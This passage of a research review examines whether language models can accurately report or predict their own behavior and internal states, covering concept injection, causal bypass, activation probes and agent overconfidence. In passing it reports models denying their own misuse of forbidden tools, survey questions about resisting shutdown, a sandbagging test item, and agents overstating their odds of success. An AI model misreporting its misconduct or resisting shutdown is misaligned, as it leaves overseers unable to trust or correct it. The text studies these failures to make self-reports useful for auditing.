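Self-reports would still be useful even if an outsider did equally well, because the outsider would need a record of the behavior to study. The gambling model can answer a question about risk without anyone showing it a gamble. That matters most to an auditor who doesn't know which habit to look for and so can't collect the record, but Kutsyk and Zieliński found the reports least dependable in that situation.

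## Whether correct self-reports come from a model's internal states

A fine-tuned model that correctly says it likes taking risks could have reached that answer in several ways. It might simulate itself by considering a gamble, finding that it would take it, and answering accordingly. It might recall "I take risks" as a fact stored during training. Or it might guess from what it knows about AI models in general. The answer alone doesn't show which method the model used, but the methods lead to different results when an experimenter asks harder questions, changes the model, or compares its answers with an outside predictor's.

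### Self-simulation, recall and inference

| | Self-simulation | Recall | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model can predict in one forward pass | Properties of short answers | Any habit it has stored a fact about | Anything typical of AI models |
| After its behavior changes | Predictions change too | Predictions go out of date | Predictions stay the same |
| Advantage over an outside model | Large, unless the outsider is a near copy | Small, if the outsider had the same training | None |
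| Main theoretical limit | Time | Size | No true hypothesis |

A model that answers without a chain of thought has to do all its work in one forward pass. If it simulates its own answer, it may not have enough layers left to work out the property it was asked about, and it can't simulate an answer that would take hundreds of passes to write. Recall and inference don't have this problem, since recalling "my stories end sadly" takes no longer than recalling "I write short words".

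The size argument applies to recall, because a model can't store its answer to every possible prompt. It can recall only facts about habits that repeat. A model that infers its behavior from what it has learned about other AI models has the same problem as the agent that wrongly believed a fair coin must favor either heads or tails. If none of those models is quite like it, even the best match will be wrong wherever its own behavior is unusual.

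The evidence so far suggests that models answer different questions about themselves in different ways. Binder and colleagues changed a model's behavior and found that its predictions matched the new behavior more often than the old, which recall would not explain. Their models also failed to predict properties of long outputs, such as stories, as one would expect if they were simulating themselves. But when Blandfort and Pawar asked models how often they misbehave, the models seemed to infer their answers.

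Some self-knowledge may not rely on any of these routes. Lindsey describes a case study in which a model seemed to use one mechanism to judge whether it knew of a person or thing and a separate one to retrieve facts about them. Such a model can correctly say that it has heard of someone without first trying to recall anything about them.

### Looking for the simulated answer

Binder and colleagues did not test whether a model computes its answer first and then reads off the property. An experimenter could test this directly by examining the network's internal activity while the model answers the Mount Fuji question. If the model simulates itself, a representation of "Fuji" should appear in the middle layers, before the layers that determine the output "u". The experimenter could then replace that representation with the one for "Everest". If the prediction changed to "v", the letter must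 have come from the simulated answer. If nothing changed, the model must have produced the letter some other way.

None of the four mechanistic studies from 2026 discussed below ran this test. Naphade and colleagues came closest when they analyzed how Qwen3-32B handles ethical dilemmas. They read off the option each layer favored and found that predicting a reasoned choice and simply choosing began to differ at layer 60 of 64.

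Part of the difference came from attention, the operation through which each token draws information from earlier ones. Copying the prediction run's more even attention into the other run accounted for 23.9% of the difference, leaving the rest unexplained. This isn't evidence that the model simulated its reasoning, which would have taken many passes.

Naphade and colleagues also asked whether ordinary fine-tuning can teach a model to predict itself. They trained Qwen3-8B to use a word assigned at random from a list of 50 as the first or second word of its answer to each of 500 questions. They then asked it questions that were not in the training, such as "What will my first word likely be?" The model had learned to give the assigned words, which it couldn't have inferred from general knowledge because they were random. But the researchers allowed only the 50 words as answers, so the model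 could have answered correctly just by associating each question with its word.

### Preferences stored where a report can use them

Atkinson and colleagues examined the weights of models that learn preferences from practice. They repeated Plunkett and colleagues' exercise with five sizes of Qwen3 model, using characters such as Gregor Samsa, who was choosing a washing machine. All five models learned to make the right choices, but only the largest, with 32 billion weights, showed signs of learning to describe the preferences behind those choices.

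A 32-billion-weight model learned to act on the intended preferences before it learned to describe its choices accurately. Partway through training, its choices fit those preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but its descriptions barely fit its choices (0.25). After three times as much training, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The researchers therefore had two versions of the model that behaved similarly, but only the later one could describe its behavior accurately.

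The researchers removed the trained weights from these versions layer by layer. The version that described itself accurately lost its preferences when they removed weights five or six layers earlier than in the other version, which suggests that the preferences had moved toward the input. They then tried to cause this shift by limiting which layers training could change. Qwen3-14B could not describe its preferences when training changed all 40 of its layers, but its descriptions were much more accurate when training could change only the first 10, 15 or 20.

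Atkinson and colleagues speculate that a model's existing machinery for putting things into words can use a preference only if the preference is stored early enough in the network. If they are right, the limit on time applies to more than self-simulation, because a model can't report a result in one pass if it computes that result too late in the pass.

They also tested whether choices and descriptions depend on the same weights. They trained 32 pairs of small adapters, each pair on one new character, with one adapter on top of the model that described itself accurately and the other on top of the model that didn't. They estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and how much it contributed to describing, then compared the two sets of estimates. A similarity of 1 would mean that the same parts mattered in the same proportions, and 0 would mean that the two sets were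 unrelated. The average was 0.34 for adapters on the accurate model and 0.08 for those on the inaccurate one.

To check this, they ranked an adapter's parts by their importance for one task, switched on only the top ones, and had the model do the other task. The accurate adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of their full effect. This is evidence against pure recall, since recalling a separately stored sentence such as "Samsa hates noise" would not require the weights that make the choices. The result also fits Wang and colleagues' finding that one vector can produce both a habit and its description.

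The evidence holds for groups of adapters, but not for each individual one. Some accurate adapters had low similarity, and Atkinson and colleagues suggest that these might produce correct self-reports through a mechanism unconnected to their choices. The preferences were also unusually simple.

### Reports that can ignore the state they describe

A model can report an internal state accurately without consulting it, if the text it has read reveals that state. Singh and colleagues found this problem in two experiments that other researchers had taken as evidence of introspection.

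In the first, Ji-An and colleagues showed a model short sentences about moral or immoral acts, such as telling a crying baby that you love or hate her. Each sentence's label depended on the model's own activations when it read the sentence. After seeing some examples, the model could predict the labels of new sentences, apparently by detecting its activations. Singh and colleagues suspected that the model was only sorting good deeds from bad ones, because the activations mostly reflected that difference.

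They therefore changed how the labels depended on the activations, so that the labels no longer tracked morality or anything else in the text. A model with access to its activations could still have learned these labels, but accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label. In another version, the labels followed the main way the activations varied, and a simple classifier that saw only the raw input, before any layer had processed it, did as well as the model.

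The second experiment used texts that contradicted what a model knew, for example by saying that Rome is the capital of France. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues measured how strongly each answer showed up in the model's activations, sorted the cases into three groups by strength, and had the model predict the group. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time about the strength of the true answer. A simple classifier that saw only the words "France" and "Rome" was right 50% of the time.

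*In-Context Neurofeedback* tested whether four open models could control their internal states. Each model had to write the same sentence 50 times, and after each attempt it received a score between 0 and 100. The models weren't told that the score depended on their activations, for instance on how positive the sentence was according to a probe. Since the words had to stay the same, a model could raise its score only by changing its internal state. On the sentiment task, the activations became more positive whether the score rewarded positivity, rewarded negativity or was random. Some settings showed real effects, but these were small and inconsistent across models. However, a model might be able to report a state that it can't control.

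Training a model to report on its internal states doesn't guarantee that its reports depend on them. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of small models to make such reports, mainly versions of Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. In the main experiment, Llama read a text and then reported how active a particular neuron had been at a particular word.

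After ordinary fine-tuning, the model accurately reported the neuron's activity on new texts. The researchers then replaced this activity with a random value while the model was reading. If the reports had come from the neuron, they would have changed to match. For neurons in the late layers, the reports were unrelated to the new values, except sometimes when the word came right before the question. The model had apparently learned which texts tend to activate these neurons. For neurons in the second layer, the correlation between reports and new values reached 0.86.

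The researchers call this failure causal bypass, because the cause of the report bypasses the thing reported. They reduced it by overwriting the neuron's value during training as well and rewarding the model for reporting the new value. Its reports then followed overwritten values much better, especially in the middle layers, and became more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. The skill did not carry over to neurons or layers not included in the training.

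These results cast doubt on studies in which a model learns from correct answers about itself and then does well on new questions. The model may be relying on clues that usually go along with the right answer. Testing whether its report depends on an internal state requires changing that state.

### Injected thoughts

Concept injection makes such a change without any special training. Lindsey first published his experiments in October 2025, using nine Claude models, the newest of which was Opus 4.1. To get a vector for a word such as "dust", he recorded the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about dust" and subtracted its average activations for other words.

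He then told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on some trials, and asked it to say whether it detected one and what it was about. On those trials he added the vector to one layer while the model read and answered the question. He counted an answer as a success if it was coherent, identified the right concept, and reported an injected thought before mentioning that concept. Requiring the report to come first excludes answers in which the model could have inferred the injection from its own writing, for example by noticing that it kept mentioning dust.

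Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when the vector was injected at the best strength and in the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. None of the nine models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. In one failed trial with "ocean" injected, the model denied noticing anything and added that the ocean remained calm. Stronger injections could make the model lose track of the question and claim to see a speck of dust.

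Naming the concept is the less impressive part, because a strong enough "dust" vector makes any model talk about dust. To say yes, the model has to register that something is out of place. Lindsey tested some simpler explanations of this:

- The vector might make the model say yes to everything. But injections did not increase the rate of yes answers to unrelated questions whose answer was no.
- The model might say yes to get a chance to talk about the concept. But when he invited it to name any concept it liked if it detected nothing, it still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.
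- Any disturbance might do. But random vectors had to be much stronger to have an effect, and then the model noticed only 9 out of 100.

The explanation in the prompt seems to matter a lot. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept.

In an experiment closer to ordinary use, Lindsey asked a model for the first word that came to mind after reading a sentence, but replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". Asked whether it had meant to say "bread", the model usually called it an accident. If Lindsey had injected the "bread" vector while the model was reading the sentence, the model was more likely to say that it had meant the word, and it made up a reason. Injecting the vector only after the word had appeared did not have this effect. So when some models judge whether a word was their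 own, their judgment apparently depends on their earlier activations. The effect was strongest when the vector was injected only a little over halfway through the network, which suggests that it relies on a different mechanism from the one for detecting injected thoughts.

Lindsey holds that a report shows introspective awareness if it is accurate, depends causally on the state it describes, doesn't rely on the model reading its own output, and comes from an internal representation of the state *as* a state. He acknowledges that he has only indirect evidence for the last criterion.

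He reserves "introspection" for access to current internal states, and would call success on the Mount Fuji question self-modeling or self-simulation. He is more willing to count reports of learned dispositions as introspection, and thinks Wang and colleagues' results on risk suggest that such reports come at least partly from a mechanism like the ones he found.

### Telling an injected thought from a strange prompt

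In Lindsey's main experiment, the trials with an injection are the only unusual ones, so a model that could detect only that something was odd would score the same as one that could detect changes to its activations. To separate these abilities, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but used an odd prompt, which told the model that it was obsessed with apples and that everything related to apples. They tested open models because people outside Anthropic cannot access the activations of Lindsey's models.

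When the only options were to report an injected thought or nothing, several open models reproduced Lindsey's pattern, but they also often reported an injected thought when the prompt had been manipulated instead. Gemma 3 27B reported one on 11% of trials with an injection, none of the ordinary trials, and 48% of trials with a manipulated prompt. This may be a reasonable answer given only two options, since the prompt really had primed the model with the concept of apples.

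The researchers therefore added "manipulated prompt" as a third option. Llama 3.1 70B answered one version of the question as follows:

| What the researchers did | Answered "nothing" | Answered "injected thought" | Answered "manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Injected a vector | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55% | 17% | 28% |

When there was an injection, Llama was about as likely to report an odd prompt as an injected thought. Singh and colleagues conclude that success in the two-option test can't show that a model monitors its own activations. Llama could partly tell the two cases apart, since it reported an injected thought more than twice as often when there was one as when the prompt was odd. With the other wording, it favored the answer "injected thought" and performed near chance.

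The failure is also odd because recognizing the manipulated prompts required no introspection. The lines about apples were in the prompt text, and Llama still answered more than half of the time that nothing had happened. It may have understood the task poorly, in which case its mistakes are weak evidence about what a more capable model could do. Singh and colleagues accept that training could probably teach models to tell the conditions apart.

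They also injected the vectors in very different places from Lindsey. In their main results, the best layer for Llama was layer 2 of 80, near the input. An injection there may be harder to distinguish from an odd prompt than one deep in the network.

### How Gemma comes to say yes

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, co-authored by Lindsey, traced how Gemma 3 27B detects injected thoughts. The researchers injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62 and looked for features that affected whether the model said yes or no.

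By default, the model answers no when asked whether a vector has been injected. A set of features in the later layers, called gates, promotes this answer and is most active when there is no injection. Hundreds of thousands of other features, mostly in the layers just after the injection, each respond to certain kinds of vector. Some are specific, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite", and others are more general. These "evidence carriers" suppress the gates, and once the gates' activity is low enough, the model can answer yes.

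The researchers confirmed this by intervening on the gates. When they injected a concept but set the gates to the levels they have without an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they injected nothing but set the gates to the levels that an injection produces, the model claimed to detect a thought up to 25% of the time. When they made the model begin its answer with "yes", resetting the gates had much less effect on whether it could name the concept, so detecting a thought and identifying it seem to be largely separate processes.

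Pretraining alone did not produce the ability to detect thoughts. The pretrained version of Gemma reported a thought in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers publish versions from successive stages of training, fine-tuning on example answers did not help. The ability appeared when the model learned from pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. The subject of those pairs hardly mattered, so the model evidently did not learn to detect thoughts by imitating examples of introspection.

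Ordinary tests may underestimate what models can detect. Training models to refuse some requests also seems to teach them to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Training a single added vector on 400 concepts raised the detection rate for 100 new ones by 75 percentage points without causing any false alarms. These gains may not extend to natural states, because in the models Tang and colleagues studied, the parts that carried overwritten values to the report overlapped only partly with those that carried natural ones.

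The study agrees with Singh and colleagues that the model detects anomalies, but finds that it does so through a fairly elaborate mechanism. The researchers ruled out the simplest explanation, that some vectors happen to point toward "yes". In that case, a vector and its opposite could not both cause a detection, but both did for 23% of the pairs of easily detected concepts they tested.

### Whether a model must represent its state as a state

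Singh and colleagues hold that introspection in the strong sense requires what they call second-order computation, in which the model represents something about its own state, for example that the state is abnormal or that an answer was a guess. They would not accept even a perfect score on their three-option test as proof of this.

They give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations are unusually large. The rule might be right every time, but it would be no more introspective than the metal strip in an old thermostat, which bends with the temperature. They compare a system that really introspects to a program that can obtain descriptions of its own variables as well as use them.

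Accuracy can't show whether a model does this, so Singh and colleagues suggest other signs. A representation of "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality. Other processes should use it, for instance to make the model hedge its answers. It should also be distinguishable from its usual trigger, which can be checked using cases where the activations are large but nobody has altered them. Gemma's gates partly pass the first test, because vectors for many different concepts suppress them. But many of the gates are also active around negative answers in ordinary text, so they may have more to do with saying no than with representing Gemma's condition.

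Lindsey's fourth criterion is much the same requirement, so he and Singh and colleagues differ mainly over whether his experiments are good evidence that models meet it. Other researchers can reject the requirement altogether. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers disagree about what introspection is, and that their criticism applies only if introspection requires a special capacity to inspect one's own states. On one rival view, people learn about their own minds largely by inference, as they learn about other people's. On another, you find out whether you believe it will rain by thinking about the weather, without examining your beliefs.

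Self-simulation resembles the second view of human self-knowledge, because a model predicts what it would write after "Near the summits of Mount" by working out how to continue the sentence. Someone who holds that view has no reason to require more than this for self-knowledge in a language model.

The requirement also matters less for using a model's reports than for understanding what kind of mind produces them. A thermostat is useful because its strip bends when the temperature changes, whether or not the strip represents anything. Atkinson and colleagues ask only that a self-report be accurate and that the process it describes cause the report. A model whose reports met both conditions could warn its developers about a harmful preference without any second-order computation. A model that reported the preference through causal bypass might keep reporting it after they had trained it away.

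## Which failures come from being smaller than the world and which from training

A language model may mispredict itself because it is smaller than the world it is part of, as any agent is, or because nothing in its training rewarded good self-predictions. The facts that models get wrong are mostly small, such as how many words an answer will take. A model can have room for such a fact and still lack it, so these errors don't show that size is the cause.

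### Sorting failures with an outside predictor

Song and colleagues compare a model with a third party to decide whether the model introspects. The same comparison can help explain failures if we check whether an outsider with the same information as the model, and no more computation, predicts the model better than the model predicts itself.

- If the outsider does better, the prediction was possible with those resources. The model's failure is then not a limit of principle on self-modeling, and its training is the likely cause.
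- If every predictor fails, the task needs information or computation that none of them has, and the limit has nothing special to do with the self.
- If making the prediction, or learning to make it, changes the behavior, self-reference is at work, as it was when the road builders read the map.

In practice, "every predictor" means every predictor that somebody has tried. An outside predictor may also do better than the model's own self-prediction because the model has the answer but doesn't give it. Blandfort and Pawar list eight points at which a self-prediction experiment can go wrong. For example, a model may misread the question, fail to access the information, or withhold it.

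A model can predict its own behavior better when asked about AI agents in general than when asked about itself. In Blandfort and Pawar's test of forbidden-tool misuse, models read the opening of each scenario and predicted their own behavior. These predictions correlated with what they did at only +0.06. When the question was about "capable AI agents in general", the same models reached +0.43 from the same text, so they were able to make the better prediction. Safety training has probably taught them to answer "never" to questions about their own misconduct.

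### Answers too long to simulate

Binder and colleagues' models failed on several questions about long answers. The models had to predict the name of the main character in a 500-word detective story they would write, whether their review of an obscure Peruvian film would be positive or negative, and whether their explanation of photosynthesis would be 1 to 10 words long, 11 to 20, or more than 20. On questions like these, most models did no better than always giving the most common answer.

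Binder and colleagues suspect these answers were too long to simulate in one forward pass. They left these questions out of their main comparison with other models, so their experiment doesn't show whether another model would have done better.

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, tested something close to that outsider. They recorded a model's activations after it had read a prompt but before it had written a word. They then trained small probes to predict features of the coming answer from those activations. The features included:

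- the length of the answer
- the number of steps in a solution to a math problem
- which of four animals a story would feature
- which option the model would choose after first explaining its reasoning

In models fine-tuned to follow instructions, the predicted lengths and step counts correlated strongly with the real ones. The probes for animals and options beat chance in every kind of model. Probes that Dong and colleagues trained on one collection of prompts did less well on another, but still worked.

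They then asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers. Pretrained models' estimates were almost unrelated to the real lengths, and most of the fine-tuned models did only slightly better. Yet a probe with about 16 units in its middle layer could extract nearly as much information about length as any of the probes did. *LARFT* (2026) similarly reports that, from about the tenth layer on, a model's activations at the first token of its answer indicate how long the whole answer will be.

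So a single forward pass contains a usable estimate of answer length, and very little extra computation can extract it. Limited time and size are therefore poor explanations for this failure. The comparison between probes and models isn't quite fair, because the probes had learned from examples and the models had not. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behavior, but they used different models. A cleaner experiment would train one model to report its answer length and compare it with a probe on the same model's activations.

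A prompt that asks for "a short paragraph" also reveals a lot about the length of the response, so the probes may be detecting the request instead of a plan. That matters for whether models plan ahead, but less for explaining the failure, because the model was given the same request.

The evidence on the detective's name is weaker. Choosing among four animals is much easier than naming a character who could be called anything, and at temperature 1 the name also depends on chance. If a model's most common name for its detective is Sarah, used in 40% of its stories, the best possible predictor will be right 40% of the time. Dong and colleagues did not test reviews. Their closest test was whether probes could predict if a model would judge a factual claim correctly after discussing it, and the probes did better than chance. Training is the likelier explanation for both failures, but nobody has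 run the experiment that would settle it.

### Giving way under pushback

Answer length is a less convincing explanation for another failure, in which a model predicted its own behavior no better than a different model did. Binder and colleagues showed a model a multiple-choice question and its earlier answer, then asked whether it would change that answer if the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" After training, Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 74.5% of the time, against a baseline of 50%. GPT-4o, trained on the same examples of Llama's behavior, predicted Llama correctly 76.5% of the time.

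The two scores are close enough to call a tie. Llama learned something from its training, but an outsider could have learned it from the same examples. The tie doesn't show that the remaining quarter of cases is unpredictable, since a third predictor might do better than both.

In Li and colleagues' experiment with hints, by contrast, Qwen had a large advantage in predicting itself. Hints may be easier to handle because the model only has to answer the same question without one line of text. To predict its reaction to pushback, it has to imagine another turn of the conversation and its own reply. This difference could explain why the target model had an advantage with hints but not with pushback, though that is a guess.

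### Decision rules and other kinds of self-knowledge

The Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine et al., 2024), a benchmark of what models know about themselves and their circumstances, includes a test of whether models can identify the rule behind their own decisions. According to Lindsey, the models scored only marginally above chance.

The models Plunkett and colleagues studied could report their own decision weights, and training made their reports more accurate. If the errors had come from a limit in principle, a little more training would not have reduced them. An outsider with a record of a model's choices does better still, because the researchers worked out the correct answers from those choices.

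Binder and colleagues used the same benchmark to test whether self-prediction training carries over to other kinds of self-knowledge. As a control, they trained a version of GPT-4o on similar tasks but put worked examples in the prompt, so that it could learn the tasks without knowing anything about itself.

| GPT-4o version | Whole benchmark | Part on predicting tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.47 | 0.26 |
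| Control training | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Self-prediction training | 0.48 | 0.41 |

After training, the model clearly improved only at predicting tokens, which is almost the task it had trained on. It did not clearly improve at coordinating with a copy of itself without communicating, or at deliberately scoring below its real ability. These comparisons included no outsider, so the sorting test is inconclusive. Still, improvement limited to what a model has practiced looks like ordinary narrow learning.

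### Training a model on its own record

Blandfort and Pawar tried to teach four models about their own habits by fine-tuning them on their measured behavior, using a large set of yes-or-no questions in 151 categories. In each category, "yes" indicates the behavior for some questions and its absence for others. A model inclined to resist being shut down would say yes to "Would you resist being shut down?" and no to "Would you be fine with being shut down?", while a model that just tends to say yes would say yes to both.

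For each category, the researchers measured how much more often a model affirmed the behavior when doing so meant saying yes than when it meant saying no. They chose this gap because it varies widely between models, so general knowledge of AI models is little help in predicting it.

Each training example showed the model several questions of one type and asked how many out of 100 such questions it would answer with yes. The correct answer was the rate the researchers had measured, such as 83. They then tested the models on 40 categories held out of training, and measured the models' behavior again because the training might have changed it.

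| Model | Before training: predictions and behavior | After training: predictions and new behavior | After training: predictions and old behavior | Change in behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 27 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 5 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 12 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 4 points |

The first three columns of numbers are correlations. All four models got better at predicting themselves, but the training also changed their behavior. The training examples described how each model behaved before training, so a model that learned them perfectly would describe its old behavior.

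Blandfort and Pawar say this partly happened to Llama, whose behavior changed most. Their figures fit Qwen better, since Qwen's predictions were closer to its old behavior than to its new behavior, while Llama's were closer to the new. Training Llama to make certain predictions about itself may have shifted its behavior toward those predictions, though nobody has tested this.

Training improved all four models' self-reports on the discrimination evaluation, but some of that improvement did not come from better self-knowledge. Gemma's correlation rose by 0.41, and 0.12 of that came from its behavior becoming more like other models', which made it easier for anyone to predict. Training brought no consistent gain on sycophancy or exam accuracy.

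The researchers also repeated Binder and colleagues' training, using 30,000 questions about single answers. Llama's accuracy on such questions rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its self-reports and its actual rates of behavior barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.19. Results were similar for three other models. Training on either single answers or rates improved predictions of that kind but not the other.

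### Why a rate is harder to know than an answer

Blandfort and Pawar's interpretation is that the forward pass that answers a prompt already contains information about the answer, so fine-tuning only has to connect this information to the model's report. But no forward pass contains a rate, so they think fine-tuning can only teach the model to associate a type of question with a number.

A model that predicts its own behavior by simulation needs many runs to estimate how often it does something. Suppose a model gives way 70% of the time. If it simulates one conversation and reports the outcome, its prediction will match what it actually does 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Always predicting that it will give way would be right 70% of the time. To estimate the rate to within about 10 points, it would need to simulate roughly 80 conversations. An outsider with a copy of the model would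 need just as many, so the difficulty comes from limited computation rather than a lack of self-knowledge.

Storing one rate for each of the 151 categories would take only about 130 bytes, since a whole number from 0 to 100 needs 7 bits. Size therefore doesn't prevent a model from knowing its rates. It doesn't know them because nothing in its training calculated them and stored them where it could use them in a report.

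The explanation also accounts for some successes. The constant vector that made Wang and colleagues' model take risks is present in every forward pass, including when the model describes itself. A tendency that appears in law questions but not in history questions has no such constant trace. Blandfort and Pawar suggest checking their account by training a probe to predict a model's rates from its activations. If the probe failed, the information would probably be missing, but if it succeeded, the model would have the information without being able to put it into words.

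### Whether repeated rounds would settle

If training on a record makes the record out of date, a developer could measure the model again, train on the new record, and repeat. Blandfort and Pawar did only one round, and they call the difficulty a "fixed-point problem". Let *r* be the rate in the record and *F*(*r*) the rate at which the model behaves after training on that record. The record is accurate only if

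*F*(*r*) = *r*

Suppose a model trained on a record that it says yes *r*% of the time then says yes *F*(*r*)% of the time, where *F*(*r*) = 20 + *r*/2. If the original model says yes 80% of the time, training on that record lowers the rate to 60%. Repeating the process with each new rate gives 50%, 45% and 42.5%. The rate approaches 40%, where the record matches the behavior.

Now suppose the training makes the model contrary, so that *F*(*r*) = 100 − *r*. Training on 80 gives 20, training on 20 gives 80, and the rounds alternate forever. The consistent answer is 50%, and a developer could find it by training on the average of the last two records. If small changes in the record cause only small changes in behavior, at least one consistent rate always exists, because a continuous curve that starts at or above 0 and ends at or below 100 must meet the line *F*(*r*) = *r*. As with the contrary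 program and the reflective oracle, a consistent answer can exist even when the obvious method doesn't find it.

The evidence from real models is mildly encouraging. Gemma's behavior changed by only 5 points, and its predictions fit its old and new behavior almost equally well, so one round was nearly enough. Any fine-tuning would probably have caused part of that change. If each round restarts from the original model, that part will be the same every time, and later rounds should change the behavior less than the first did.

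Another approach is to keep updating the record the model learns from. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, as it did household chores in a text-based simulation. At each step, the agent stated how confident it was that it would finish the task. In each of 120 rounds, it made six attempts at each of four tasks, and the training rewarded confidence that matched the outcome. The average gap between its confidence and its success rate fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it didn't get worse at the chores. The agent always learned about a version of itself that was at most one round old.

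Self-predictions can also be fragile. Binder and colleagues noticed that a model lost its ability to predict itself if they changed its behavior with too many new examples. Early tests suggested that mixing in some self-prediction examples helped.

### Forecasting success on long tasks

A coding agent could usefully estimate its chance of success before starting a long task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic 499 real software problems and asked them to estimate their chance of success after every action. All ten were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. Only four of the ten were significantly better at telling their successes from their failures at the end than after the first action.

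*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 harder problems. A second copy of the same model reviewed each finished solution and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Actual success rate | Average forecast after review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% |

An outsider who knew only the success rates would have done much better on average. For GPT-5.2-Codex, always forecasting a 73% chance of success gives an average squared error of 0.37, while always forecasting its actual success rate of 35% gives 0.23. When Kaddour and colleagues applied a standard statistical correction to the model's forecasts, the average gap between forecast and result nearly disappeared, so the overconfidence is not a limit in principle. GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini were also overconfident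 about other models' solutions, not just their own. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own solutions 23 points higher than those of other companies' models, but Gemini rated GPT's solutions 19 points higher than its own.

Correcting an agent's average estimate doesn't help it tell which tasks it will fail. The three models scored between 0.51 and 0.58 at ranking solved tasks above failed ones after reviewing the solutions, where 0.5 is guessing. They did slightly better before attempting the tasks, scoring between 0.53 and 0.64, though the differences could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that the reviewing model becomes more confident when a solution looks plausible. In one case, the model estimated a 45% chance of success because it was unsure of a technical detail, then raised its estimate to 82% after seeing a wrong solution that looked sound.

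In the part of Hathidara's study based on recorded attempts, training raised the agent's score from near 0.5 to 0.68 on household chores, 0.72 on text adventure games and 0.85 on a simulated shopping site. A simple outside predictor, a formula that used only the number of steps so far and the length of the agent's output, scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, beating the trained agent on the first two. An agent that is still going after many steps has usually gone wrong, and detecting this doesn't require self-knowledge. After removing what the formula could explain, Hathidara found that the trained agent's confidence still carried some information, with scores of 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, while the untrained agent's carried almost none.

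When an agent makes several attempts at the same task, no predictor can tell which will succeed before they diverge, because they all start from the same situation and diverge through random choices. Hathidara found that the trained agent could tell from its first step which tasks it would fail, but had much more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

Models also often fail to learn from their own record, even when it is in their context window. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine coding jobs, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure, and chose the jobs so that the model had an even chance of being able to do each one. Models could see their past jobs and results throughout. Some, including several Claude Sonnet versions, learned to turn more jobs down and made money. But every model still estimated its average chance of success at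 above 50% after repeatedly failing. Counting the past results would have given a better estimate, so being smaller than the world can't be the reason for this failure.

A model that turns down a task doesn't find out whether it could have done it, so an underconfident agent could keep turning down tasks it can do, just as the Self-AIXI agent never enters the room with the $100 button.

### Reasoning before predicting

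Written reasoning gives a model more forward passes, so it should help when the model lacks time to predict its behavior. On a short task, though, the model can write out its answer before predicting it, which is hardly a prediction. Barkan and colleagues turned reasoning off for single-step coding problems because a model could otherwise solve the problem in its hidden reasoning before stating its chance of success.

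On the long software tasks, where a model can't do that, reasoning models forecast no better than the others, and some did worse. Barkan and colleagues had expected the opposite. Blandfort and Pawar found gains from reasoning, but not in self-knowledge. The table shows how much the correlation between a model's predictions and its actual behavior changed when the model reasoned before predicting from the exact test questions.

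| Model | Question about itself | Question about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.06 | +0.26 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +0.19 | +0.28 |

For two of the three models, reasoning helped more when the question wasn't about the model. Reasoning also changes the behavior being predicted, so a prediction made with reasoning on may not match how the model behaves with reasoning off. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, refused to answer a question about its record of tool misuse with reasoning off but answered it with reasoning on.

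Naphade and colleagues reported evidence to the contrary. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 had partial success at predicting the choices it makes with reasoning. If that result holds up, reasoning may sometimes improve self-predictions less than the compute it uses suggests. Blandfort and Pawar propose a more direct test, in which a model has to write its answer to each question and then turn that answer into a prediction. If its predictions improved, that would mean models can simulate themselves but don't unless told to.

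### The failures sorted

The table applies the sorting test to the failures above. "Training" covers both missing training and training that taught the wrong answer.

| Failure | Result of the test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Denying misuse of forbidden tools | The same models did better when asked about AI agents in general | Training |
| Length of an answer | A small probe on the model's activations succeeded where the model's own estimates failed | Training |
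| Name of a story's main character | Probes could predict a choice among four animals, but nobody tried open-ended names | Probably training, plus chance above temperature 0 |
| Sentiment of a review | No outsider tried, though probes predicted similar choices | Open, probably training |
| Giving way under pushback | Another model did equally well (76.5% against 74.5%) | No sign of a limit special to the self |
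| Identifying one's own decision rule | Near chance in 2024, much better after later training | Training |
| No transfer to other self-knowledge tests | No outsider tried | Open, looks like narrow training |
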